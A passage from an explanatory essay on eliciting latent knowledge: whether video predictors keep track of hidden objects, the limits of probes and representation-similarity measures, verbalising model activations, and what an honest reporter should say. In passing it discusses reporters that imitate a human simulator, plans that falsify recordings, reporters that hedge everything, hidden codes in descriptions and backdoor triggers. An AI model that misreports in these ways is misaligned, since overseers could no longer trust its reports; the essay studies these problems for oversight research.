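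The middle-sized of the three released models placed the ball in the strip in 92 per cent of scenes for the first quarter-second and in none for the next. The largest model's figure fell from 98 per cent to 17 per cent. Results were somewhat better when the ball had stopped moving before it disappeared. From half a second on, the middle-sized model placed it in the strip in 41 per cent of scenes on average, but copying the last visible features would have done so in about 97 per cent.

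Xie and Alanwar then tried a box that closes over the ball, moves along and later opens. They looked for the ball in several ways:

| Where they looked | Result |
|---|---|
| Encoder's features for the closed box, read by a probe trained on them | Scores of 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect, for 3.5 seconds |
| Predictor's estimate of the opened box, compared with the two versions | Closer to "ball" in 5% of scenes after half a second, in none after two seconds |
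| The same estimate, read by the encoder's probe | Ball in 2% of scenes after half a second, in none later |
| The same estimate, read by a new probe trained on it | Tells scenes with the ball from scenes without it at 0.99 to 1.00 |

The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames where the ball was in full view, so its score may only show that, like the hard disk, it contains the input. The predictor's estimate is more surprising. The new probe can tell a ball in the box from a ball that left the scene as the box closed, so information about the ball reaches the estimate. But the estimate doesn't show a ball when the box opens, so the predictor fails to use that information in the forecast that depends on it.

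The result also depends on how much of the surrounding scene is visible. V-JEPA 2 was trained on clips with about 90 per cent of the frame hidden, whereas the main test hid only a strip. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90 per cent of the rest, the middle-sized model improved, keeping information about the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the smallest and largest models did not. Xie and Alanwar hypothesise that a predictor fills a gap from its surroundings at that moment when enough of them are visible, and uses the past only when it has to, but some of their own training runs count against this.

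Further training changed what the predictor kept. After 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with boxes, it predicted a ball in the opened box in every scene where one had gone in, and in almost none of the controls, though the training scenes came from the same renderer as the test. When the last frames of a clip showed that a hidden ball had gone, this predictor still placed the ball in the strip in at least 65 per cent of scenes until 1.6 seconds. Another version, trained on real video with some patches hidden from a certain moment on, tended to leave a moving ball where it was last seen, so its predictions preserved the ball's existence but not its location.

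### Misleading signs of memory

IntPhys-2019, a widely used test of physical understanding, pairs possible and impossible videos and checks whether the model's prediction error is higher for the impossible one. The middle-sized V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2 per cent in Xie and Alanwar's version, although it loses track of a hidden ball almost at once. Training on boxes raised the score to 93.3 per cent, but training without any hidden contents to remember raised it to about 94 per cent. Even training on clips in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7 per cent. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model keeps track of a hidden object, at least for these versions. Xie and Alanwar's implementation does not reproduce some published scores.

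Controls matter just as much when researchers compare probabilities. Xie and Alanwar tested Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a model that predicts the next piece of a video from the earlier ones, on scenes where a ball was inside a moving box. The model appeared to remember the ball when they compared these scenes with ones where no ball ever appeared. The effect vanished when they used comparison scenes where the ball had rolled out of view just as the box closed. The model's predictions reflected a ball somewhere in the scene, but not that it was in the box. When the box stayed still, both comparisons showed evidence of memory, in 87 to 97 per cent of 30 scenes.

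A predictor trained on videos of coins in human hands learned a shortcut much like a human simulator. Xie and Alanwar added coins to real videos of open palms that close and reopen, and trained the predictor on clips where the hand either held the coin or never had one. On test clips where someone took the coin away before the hand closed, the predictor expected the coin to reappear every time. It had learned that a hand that once held a coin still does. When they added clips with removed coins to the training and trained the encoder as well, this fixed the error on eight held-out events, a small sample. Before this training, the encoder's output retained little information about the coin once the fingers closed, and a probe scored only 0.56 to 0.59.

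Nearly all of this evidence comes from one renderer, with a single row and rigid shapes. Xie and Alanwar did not test newer or action-conditioned versions of V-JEPA 2, or any model with a built-in memory. They cite Esmati and colleagues (2026), who found that video diffusion models, another kind of generator, also hold physical information that doesn't appear in their videos.

Nobody in these tests asked which of two similar objects is which, so the marble question remains untested. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), which introduces a benchmark and training data for video generators, lists object identity among the subjects that existing benchmarks do not cover properly.

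### What a failed probe shows

A fact that a probe cannot find in a network's activity may still be there in another form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a network trained on Othello games represents each disc linearly as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white, which is what people would naturally ask about.

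Suppose a feature is $+1$ when a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turns, $+1$ means the disc is black, and on White's turns it means the disc is white. If Black's and White's turns are equally common, the feature has no correlation with the colour black over all positions, so a linear probe for colour that uses only this feature does no better than chance. Someone who also knows whose turn it is can read every disc's colour exactly from such features.

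The V-JEPA 2 results show two more ways a probe can miss a fact. The encoder's probe found almost nothing in the predictor's output, but a new probe trained on that output succeeded nearly every time. A ball that had seemed lost also reappeared in the forecast for another second when the researchers changed how much of the scene was visible. A failed probe therefore rules out only one kind of probe, trained on certain examples and applied to one place in the network under one set of conditions. A more powerful probe rules out more when it fails, but when it succeeds, it may have computed the fact itself, as the work on alignment maps showed.

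Even a good probe can fail because it had too few examples or unsuitable training. One way to check is to run the same probe on a network that is known to keep the fact. Xie and Alanwar would add such a network, with an explicit memory, before anything else. If the probe succeeds there and fails on the network in question, the failure is stronger evidence that the fact is absent, but not proof.

Proving absence under the existence test requires finding two situations with different answers but the same state. Such a pair is unlikely in a transformer while the relevant frames are in its context window.

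### An experiment that would settle the point

A decisive experiment would therefore test video predictors only after the frames that show the fact have left the window. Researchers could train the networks on long recordings in which someone puts two similar objects into two boxes, then compare pairs of recordings that differ only in which object went where, with identical frames still in the window. Anything a network still has about the arrangement must then have been carried forward by its own computation. If its states for the two recordings are identical, the network has dropped the fact. If they differ, researchers can train a simple probe on the state and then swap the two arrangements inside the network. If the forecast changes as it would for the other recording, the network both keeps the fact and uses it.

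The experiment would need to vary how often the fact matters later, from never, to 1 recording in 100, to every recording. If networks trained on ordinary video, including real scenes with hidden objects, reliably keep facts that matter in 1 recording in 100 or fewer, then the argument that a good predictor can lack the answer applies mainly to idealised predictors. If they drop such facts while still forecasting very well, the vault's owner cannot infer from good forecasts that her predictor registers a rare theft.

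## Do separately trained networks, and people, arrive at the same concepts?

The vault's owner may have a reason besides its good forecasts to expect her predictor to keep track of the diamond. If capable learners end up with much the same concepts however they are built and trained, the predictor should have a counterpart to the human concept of a diamond being in a room.

### Comparing two networks

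Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging in how they represent data. They surveyed cases in which different networks had come to represent data more alike over time, and found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that the networks are approaching a single statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal reality.

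The units of one network don't correspond to the units of another, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same items. They take a set of pictures, each paired with a matching text. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space, and a language model does the same with each text. If the two networks arrange the items similarly, pictures that lie close together should have texts that lie close together.

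A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of items is in one network with how similar it is in the other, and gives a single score from 0 to 1 for all pairs. For each item, a local measure finds the ten nearest items in each network and calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. If a photograph of a bridge and the text about that bridge have four neighbours in common, that item scores 0.4.

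### Agreement by chance

Some of the reported agreement comes from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even if the networks have nothing in common. Suppose that each of two networks outputs $d$ independent random numbers for each of $n$ items. Their usual CKA score is still about

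$$\frac{d}{n+d},$$

which is 0.5 if the width equals the number of items and 0.89 if it is eight times as large. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues re-examined, this ratio of width to items ran from 0.19 to 8. Real activity is less evenly spread than random numbers, so chance usually adds less to its score. The neighbour measure hardly suffers. With 1,024 items, chance gives it a score of 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, at any width.

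Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the texts so that pictures no longer go with their own texts, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they know the score $\tau$ that unrelated data exceed only 5 per cent of the time. This score becomes the new zero:

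$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5.

They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 pictures and their texts. Before the correction, more capable language models matched the vision models more closely by both global and local measures. After it, the correlation between a language model's capability and its match with the vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, both global measures. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour measure, which is local. Video models showed the same pattern.

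The networks match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. A version of CKA that responds only to nearby points showed no alignment after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it. They add that similarity scores have no true scale, so their results can give evidence of convergence or its absence but cannot prove either.

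*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in two ways. The global measures compare distances across the whole set, while the neighbour measure compares relations within small groups. The weak global result could come from the scale or from the use of distances, so the paper tests relations and distances at both scales.

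### Lookalikes

Even if two networks agreed perfectly about which situations are neighbours, the vault's owner would not learn what she wants to know. Both networks would probably place a diamond next to a perfect picture of one, because the footage is the same, so they would agree only about how things look. A random sample of 1,024 situations also has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including a theft that happens in one situation in a million.

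*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that scores measuring how two sets of data vary together can't decide between two readings that fit a representation equally well. For example, a feature may fit both "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond". Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to account for what a network does with its representations in a task.

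*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a general claim about shared structure in embeddings, but finds the idea of converging on reality unclear. The probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Knowledge of that distribution would be a representation, but the Platonic hypothesis doesn't describe it. That knowledge could also take different forms, since two systems can both predict perfectly even if only one remembers where a marble went.

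Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could converge on the same distinction even if people have no concept for it.

### Putting a state into words

A more direct way to compare a network's concepts with human ones is to translate its internal state into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this for three of Anthropic's Claude language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

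Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the model's activity at one point in a text and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, or word pieces. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activity. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the activity means. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

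$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{reconstruction error}}{\text{error from always guessing the average activity}}.$$

The researchers first trained both parts on summaries of texts, which usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. After the main training, the systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance is therefore lost when the state is described in words and then reconstructed. This loss doesn't measure how much of the state human language cannot express, because the descriptions are short and the score kept rising with the logarithm of training time. The recovered share also doesn't measure how many questions a description can answer. Suppose a state consists of 1,000 independent numbers that vary equally, one of which records whether the diamond is there. A description could convey 700 of the others exactly and score 0.7 without answering the owner's question, while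 one that gave only the diamond's presence would answer it and score 0.001.

Good reconstruction doesn't require readable text. In early experiments without the practice on summaries, some runs ended in garbled text while the score rose. The researchers therefore checked the finished descriptions for a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstruction relies on their ordinary meaning.

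The descriptions can also identify what the model is about to do. After the first line of a couplet, one description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted the change back into activity and added it to the model's state. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but only about half of the attempts worked as intended.

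The descriptions are less reliable on details than on themes. One description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle that the text never names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and for claims that recur at several points in the text. That would not be enough for the vault, where the theme might be "a gem in a guarded room" but we need to know whether the gem is there tonight. They also worry that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a built-in secret trigger might be unable to describe it, even if other methods can detect it.

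### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller figure in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the parts of a language model's state that it is ready to express. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed the direction in the model's activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Their *J-space* consists of the states that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

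The J-space part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activity. Even when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about a familiar concept, the median share of the concept's representation inside the J-space was 6 to 7 per cent. Yet verbal reports depend mostly on this small part. In one test, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped that item's representation for another's. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest.

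Most of the activity lies outside the J-space, but that doesn't mean it is unrelated to human concepts. More than 90 per cent of an ordinary concept's representation also lies outside the J-space, and the features there are mostly syntax and bookkeeping. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many human concepts.

A model can still use information from outside its J-space to answer a human question. In one experiment, a model continued a text with fixed-width lines, which required it to track how many characters each line contained. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and an intervention that changes any J-space number in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. The same intervention then changed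 its answer to 65. So the model had been using a count that was not in reportable form, and it put the count into that form when asked.

The J-space figure is compatible with the 60 to 80 per cent for the descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activity lies along directions tied to single tokens, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much of the activity a second network can rebuild from a whole paragraph.

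### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes acquire a network's concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether it has concepts that people lack but could learn.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the activity of AlphaZero's network and searched for simple directions that lie behind its plans, including plans spanning several moves. They kept a direction only if it contained information that appears in the network's activity for AlphaZero's own games but not for human games, and if it helped another AI program that didn't already have the concept. They then turned the remaining directions into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters.

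In one of these positions, most players would capture on the square h5 with a rook, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found the moves that fitted the concepts more often than before. The researchers didn't need to name the concepts, because they relied on the players to generalise from examples.

The study shows that exceptionally gifted players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. It can't show what share they can learn, because the second filter removed every concept that another program failed to learn. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that they may miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

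### Looking for concepts that nobody has

Pierucci and colleagues use the term xeno-representations for concepts that people could not grasp even with help. Let $M$ be the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and let $H$ be the subset that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the members of $X = M \setminus H$.

Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside networks. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has met aliens in such a large universe, and they answer that researchers have mostly searched for familiar things. Training a probe requires labeled examples of a concept that people already have. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers commonly judge it by whether they can name what it finds. Natural language autoencoders and the J-space have a similar limit, since the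 autoencoders produce descriptions in human language and the J-space starts from a vocabulary.

A search without this bias would start from the network. Pierucci and colleagues would look for an internal structure that appears reliably across contexts and that changes the model's computation or behaviour when someone alters it. It would be a candidate if it stayed stable while attempts to describe it in words gave weak or shifting results. A candidate might still have an ordinary meaning that nobody had thought of.

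Their examples are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Expectation violation" would describe this feature only roughly. They leave it to experiment whether trained models contain such features, and their argument from counting possible properties does not settle this question.

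### Extra concepts and missing answers

Confirming a xeno-representation would not show that no faithful translator exists. An additional concept can only divide a predictor's states more finely, so a predictor that passes the existence test without it also passes with it. Four imaginary predictors show that having alien concepts does not determine whether a predictor lacks an answer. Here $\xi$ stands for a quantity that no human concept fits.

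| What the predictor stores | Does it have a concept that people lack? | Is there a translator for "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| What is at each position | no | yes |
| What is at each position, and $\xi$ | yes | yes |
| Only the coming footage | no | no |
| The coming footage, and $\xi$ | yes | no, unless $\xi$ supplies what the footage lacks |

The predictor that stores only footage fails the test even though it contains nothing alien. A predictor whose concepts are all unfamiliar could still pass, for example if the diamond were there exactly when an odd number of the predictor's unnamed units were on.

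If no translator existed, people would make some distinction that the machine does not. Schut and colleagues include a region for such distinctions in their diagram of human and machine knowledge. Pierucci and colleagues' diagram has no such region because they define $H$ as part of $M$, and they take no position on whether a model can capture every distinction that people make.

Searching for human concepts therefore makes a network look more familiar than it is. It does not show how many human concepts the network lacks, since researchers tend to look for concepts they have reason to expect. A fairer count would start with questions that people wrote before examining the network, and would report every failure along with the successes. For each failure, researchers could then look for conclusive evidence that the concept is absent. Such evidence would be two situations where the question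 has different right answers but the network is in the same state.

Instead of random pictures, convergence studies could show several independently trained predictors matched recordings of a real diamond and a perfect picture of one. If every predictor represented the two scenes differently and used the difference in its forecasts, this would be evidence that prediction itself tends to produce the concept of a real diamond. If the predictors represented both scenes the same way, their agreement about everything else would not help the owner tell whether the diamond is real.

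### Networks that did not learn from people

Most of this evidence comes from networks that learned from human material. Language models learn to predict what people write, and people write in human concepts, so a model without the concept of a diamond would predict text about diamonds badly. Of the five families of vision models that Gröger and colleagues compared, one learned from categories that people had assigned to pictures and two from captions. The other two, MAE and DINOv2, learned from unlabeled pictures, but people had chosen what to photograph.

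The methods for putting states into words depend even more on human material. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, and the J-space requires a vocabulary. A predictor that has only processed camera frames or voltages has no words, so researchers would need a separate model to describe its states. To train that model initially, they would need descriptions of what was happening in each recording, which people can reliably supply only for situations they understand. The 2021 report started from this problem.

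AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, and Schut and colleagues cite earlier work that found human-like chess concepts in it. But its input was a chess position with the pieces already identified, so it didn't have to discover concepts like the rook.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closest to studying a footage predictor. It trained models to predict what happens in five simulated control tasks, and each predictor used a different existing vision model whose weights stayed fixed. The predictors built on transformers such as MAE became more similar to a reference model as they trained, while the one built on ResNet, an older design, remained dissimilar. Some of the parts that represent how a scene changes could also be exchanged between the better predictors.

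The vision models had already learned from ordinary pictures, however, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would develop from raw sensor readings alone. The split between designs also suggests that some of the agreement comes from similar architecture rather than from the world the predictors share.

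## What an honest report would be in each case

Good forecasts and agreement between networks don't guarantee that the vault's predictor records the fact its owner asks about. The owner therefore has to decide what her reporter should output when it can't give a plain answer. "I don't know" could mean that the predictor never recorded the fact, that nobody can read the record, or that the question has no answer, and she would act differently in each case.

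### The most probable value

Friedl and colleagues separate honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is right. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. Let $\mathcal{M}^A$ be the agent's model, $o$ what it observes and $Y$ the variable in question. The answer $y$ is honest if and only if

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y \mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat y \mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value } \hat y.$$

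In one of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee falsely believes his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report. He is also honest, because he gives his best guess.

The definition doesn't account for how sure the agent is. Suppose its model gives a 70 per cent chance that the stone on the pedestal is the one from yesterday, and the owner asks, "Is this the same diamond?" Friedl and colleagues list several ways to understand a question put to an uncertain agent. If the owner is asking what the agent believes outright, it may have nothing to report. If she wants a probability, the answer is 70 per cent, and if she wants a best guess, the answer is "yes". They adopt the best-guess reading, partly because today's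 language models mostly make plain assertions, and they say that the other readings would need a different definition.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a forum post that predates the 2021 report, allows fuller answers. It treats an ideal person's answer as a function of all her probabilities. Asked whether there is a cat in the room, she might say that one was there until recently but has probably just left.

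Both approaches need probabilities for whatever the question is about. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, which they list as a limitation. They ask what honesty would mean when a question concerns a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model, but leave this open. In that case neither side of the inequality exists, so no answer counts as honest or dishonest under the definition. They also claim that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is always attainable, even for an agent that knows little, and they prove that no feedback-based training strategy is certain to produce an honest agent. Both results depend on the same assumption.

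The forum post has the same gap, because its function takes as input probabilities over the states of the world that a person recognises, and a machine with a different model assigns probabilities to other states.

Part of the gap is easy to close. The predictor that stores what is at each position has no variable for "where the diamond is", but we can add up the probabilities of all the arrangements with the diamond on the pedestal, treat the sum as the predictor's probability, and base the honest answer on it. This method is a translator, so it fails where no translator exists, where nobody can find one, and where no fact determines which arrangements should count.

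### When the state lacks the answer

Suppose again that a guard cleans two lookalike diamonds overnight. This time the camera records her hands, and on 70 per cent of nights she returns each stone to its own place. The predictor has not retained how her hands moved, just as the smallest perfect predictor does not retain which marble is in which box. In the morning the owner points to the stone on the left and asks whether it is the same diamond as yesterday.

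If the reporter has to give the most probable answer, it will answer "yes" every morning and be wrong after every swap. The rule does worse with the one-in-a-million undetectable thefts, because the most probable answer is then always that the diamond is safe.

The reporter could instead give the 70 per cent, which comes from counting how often the guard returned the stones to their places in recordings that people had labelled. This is not the predictor's probability, because the predictor's model has no variable for which stone is which. The figure holds only while new nights resemble the recorded ones. If the SmartVault's search settles on a plan in which the guard always swaps the stones, the predictor's state stays the same, so the reporter still gives 70 per cent.

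Friedl and colleagues describe a weather agent that is in a better position. It learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and always reads zero. If it is capable, it ignores the gauge and answers from how windy the place usually is and the other instruments' readings. It has no direct measurement of the wind either, but its model has a variable for wind, so the probability it reports is its own and changes with the evidence.

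The owner cannot tell these two kinds of probability apart from the number alone, so the reporter can also report the probability it would have assigned without reading the predictor's state. If both are 70 per cent, the state has contributed nothing. If reading the state raises the probability from 70 to 99 per cent, the state contains some information about the stones.

One might hope to train a reporter to say "My model does not settle this" at the right times. Suppose trainers give it 1 point for a right answer, take away 9 for a wrong one and give 0 for that admission. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering pays on average

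$$p - 9(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. The reporter would then decline to answer about the cleaned stones. But for undetectable thefts $p$ is 0.999999, so it would confidently say that the diamond is safe, although the state is just as uninformative about the theft as about the swap. The owner needs to know whether the state bears on her question, and a rule based on confidence does not reward the reporter for telling her.

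A gentler scoring rule has the opposite fault. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only if people find it unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that small mistakes by data labellers don't count against an honest reporter. They note that one probability is hardly ever unambiguously worse than another. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave it a 10 per cent chance of staying has not clearly answered worse than one that gave it 90 per cent. Under this rule, a reporter could hedge on everything without being penalised.

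Their remedy is to question the reporter about one possible course of events at a time. The predictor draws a complete set of values for its latent variables, the question has a definite answer for that draw, and the answers across many draws give a probability. This works when the uncertainty is about the values of the predictor's latent variables. But if none of those variables records which stone is which, the question still has no definite answer for any draw.

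The reporter could also watch the recording and guess. If the guard's hands are easy to follow, the guess might be right 95 per cent of the time, so this could be the most accurate of the three reports. A human simulator would say the same thing, but that does no harm as long as the reporter labels it as a guess from the recording. The SmartVault's search also has to treat it as a guess. If the search counts "probably the same, judging by the recording" as a "yes", plans that falsify recordings will score well again.

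These reports can be combined, but the admission should come first, so that the owner knows that no question she asks will help and that she needs a new observation. Friedl and colleagues give the discovery of Neptune as an example. Astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from where they had calculated. In the paper's formal terms, the telescope added an input to Galle's decision. For the owner, the new observation might come from a jeweller with photographs of both stones.

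### When nobody can read the answer

Now suppose the predictor does track each stone, by tiny flaws inside it, and uses this in its forecasts, but in a scrambled form that nobody can decode. The predictor's state determines whether the stone on the left is the one from yesterday.

The definition of honesty gives an odd result here, because Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model and ignore limits on computing power. The honest answer is therefore the decoded one, since the state makes one value certain, even for a reporter that cannot decode the state and has only the usual 70 per cent. A workable definition would have to set a computing budget and count an answer as honest if it gives the most probable value that anyone could work out from the state within that budget. By that standard, "yes" at 70 per cent can be honest although the state rules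 it out.

The simplest course is to abstain. If the SmartVault treats an abstention as a "no", it carries out only plans whose results someone can read. This protects the diamond, but the owner gives up many good plans. Christiano and colleagues worry that plans nobody can follow may work very well, and that somebody will then build systems that use them even if more careful owners refuse to.

She could also ask only about observable consequences, such as "If a jeweller compared this stone with last year's photographs, would she report a match?" This question needs no translation, because the predictor can forecast footage of the jeweller giving her report. But an honest answer about the report can still mislead the owner about the stone. If a thief has stolen the diamond and bribed the jeweller, the predictor will correctly forecast that she will report a match. The forecast may also be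 poor if jewellers seldom appeared in the training recordings.

The third option is an approximate answer with a stated error. Researchers can train a reporter on nights when people know where each stone went and test it on other such nights. If it makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tests, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate $\varepsilon$ is below the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

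$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

It takes about three thousand tests without an error to put the error rate below one in a thousand, and about three million to put it below one in a million. The labels must be wrong less often than the rate being tested for. Christiano and colleagues think that people could be right in all but about one case in a billion if an AI critic pointed out how they might be wrong and they left doubtful cases unlabelled. But the measured rate applies only to nights like the test nights, which people understood.

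The owner might gain some protection by training several reporters in different ways. Christiano and colleagues would combine many methods and distrust an observation if any resulting reporter flags it as mistaken. Disagreement between reporters is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because they were all trained on the same kind of labels and may have learned the same shortcut.

None of these options produces a report that anyone can certify as faithful. Certification would mean comparing the report with what the predictor has worked out, and nobody has that in readable form:

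- An abstention makes no claim about the diamond, but nobody can show that a longer search would have failed to find a translator.
- Checks on the jeweller's actual reports can confirm the forecasts of her reports, but not an answer about the stone.
- A measured error rate compares answers with the truth in cases people understand, and a human simulator does equally well there.

Anyone who finds a readable quantity still has to establish what role it plays. *Two challenges for ELK*, a forum post, describes how hard it is to distinguish a model's beliefs from its other representations. For example, a system that compares plans must represent outcomes it is only considering. A quantity that tracks "the stones have changed places" might represent the outcome of one of those plans, not what the system believes happened last night.

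*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a related distinction between dishonesty, which is stating something the system takes to be false, and incompetence, which is stating a falsehood it takes to be true. Where researchers cannot see what a model takes to be true, if anything, honesty is "operationally undefined". This applies to the reporter for the scrambled state, because people can count its wrong answers but cannot sort them into dishonest and incompetent ones.

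The way the reporter was selected could still provide a certificate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if a reporter is the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well, that would be some evidence for its other answers. This evidence would be a certificate only if the fastest such function had to be the translator, and their example of the robber who first rigs the camera shows that it need not be.

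### When the question has no answer

After the slow thief has replaced the diamond's atoms over ten years, the owner still has "the same diamond" if that means the object on the pedestal, but not if it means the original carbon.

A reporter that must give the most probable value has to choose one of these meanings without telling her. Giving a probability is no better, because "50 per cent" suggests that something remains to be found out, and she might hire a detective to find it. The question would still be open even if the reporter described the position of every atom over the whole ten years.

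The reporter can reject the question's assumption and say that nothing here is simply "the same diamond" or simply a different one. This is accurate but doesn't mention the thief. Christiano and colleagues discuss a ship whose parts people gradually replace, and say they don't much care whether it is the same ship. They care why it looks the same, since the usual reason is that people chose similar parts. A useful rejection would therefore add that there has always been a diamond on the pedestal, but someone has taken all of its original atoms.

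Alternatively, the reporter can offer a replacement concept that does have an answer, such as "the same for the purposes of a sale". The best replacement depends on why she asked, and no fact about the vault can settle that choice. If she wants to sell the stone, it is the same in the ways that matter, which are cut, weight and clarity. But if a company made the diamond from carbon in her grandmother's ashes, the atoms matter, and by that standard it is not the same.

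### Extending a concept takes values

Some alignment researchers argue that people face such a choice whenever they apply a concept to a new kind of case. Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event sort pilots into licensed and unlicensed, and a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. They can put her in either group or create a third, and all three choices are consistent with the facts. She belongs with the unlicensed pilots if the organisers drew the distinction to comply with the law, but with the licensed ones if they drew it to prevent accidents.

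The reporter's trainers deliberately teach it only plain facts, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. They hope that people can then learn the facts about a plan and judge it by their own values. No one replaced a diamond atom by atom on any of the training nights, so both meanings of "the same diamond" fit every label. People would choose between the meanings based on their goals. The reporter cannot learn that choice from the labels, because they contain no information about goals.

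A reporter that stops where the familiar cases end may also need values to find that point. If an operation turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would all look healthy, but its enzymes would no longer fit the molecules in ordinary food, and it would starve. Doing the same to a diamond would change nothing that anyone cares about, and moving or turning either of them is harmless. Whether a rearrangement leaves the familiar range therefore depends on what matters about the thing, and a trainer who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could not have warned the reporter about the dog.

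There is also an attempt to turn this into a proof of impossibility. Suppose some method always finds a reporter that never wrongly says "yes", and that correctly says "yes" in at least one case beyond those it learned from. Now suppose we add the new cases to the training data and run the method again, and keep repeating this. If every round has a predictor whose state contains what the next reporter needs, the process can stop only when it has covered every case. Some of these would be so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to judge them. A few labels about plain facts would then determine how people ought to revise their concepts, which seems absurd, so perhaps no such method exists.

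Its proposers say they have no formal result, and the argument has several weak points. Repetition cannot create information. The conclusion is not absurd if the original labels, together with what the predictors have learned, settle the further cases. Otherwise, the method must fail at the first case they leave open. The argument also depends on the method never giving a wrong "yes", and a 1 per cent chance of one in each round leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 rounds without one. Most importantly, the argument considers only cases where the question has a true answer, so the process could cover every perfectly hidden theft without ever reaching the diamond with replaced atoms.

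The argument is convincing if the reporter must say "yes" or "no" in every case, but much weaker if it may also say that a question has no settled answer. A planner that carries out only plans with a clear "yes" does not need to know where the clear cases end, provided the reporter withholds "yes" when in doubt. The mirror-image dog remains a problem, since an incautious reporter would say that it is healthy. The ordinary question "Will it be able to eat?" would expose the trouble, but someone has to think to ask it.

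### Plain questions about ordinary things

Christiano and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty with what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter has to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. It does not have to explain new concepts or mention important events that she has no way of asking about.

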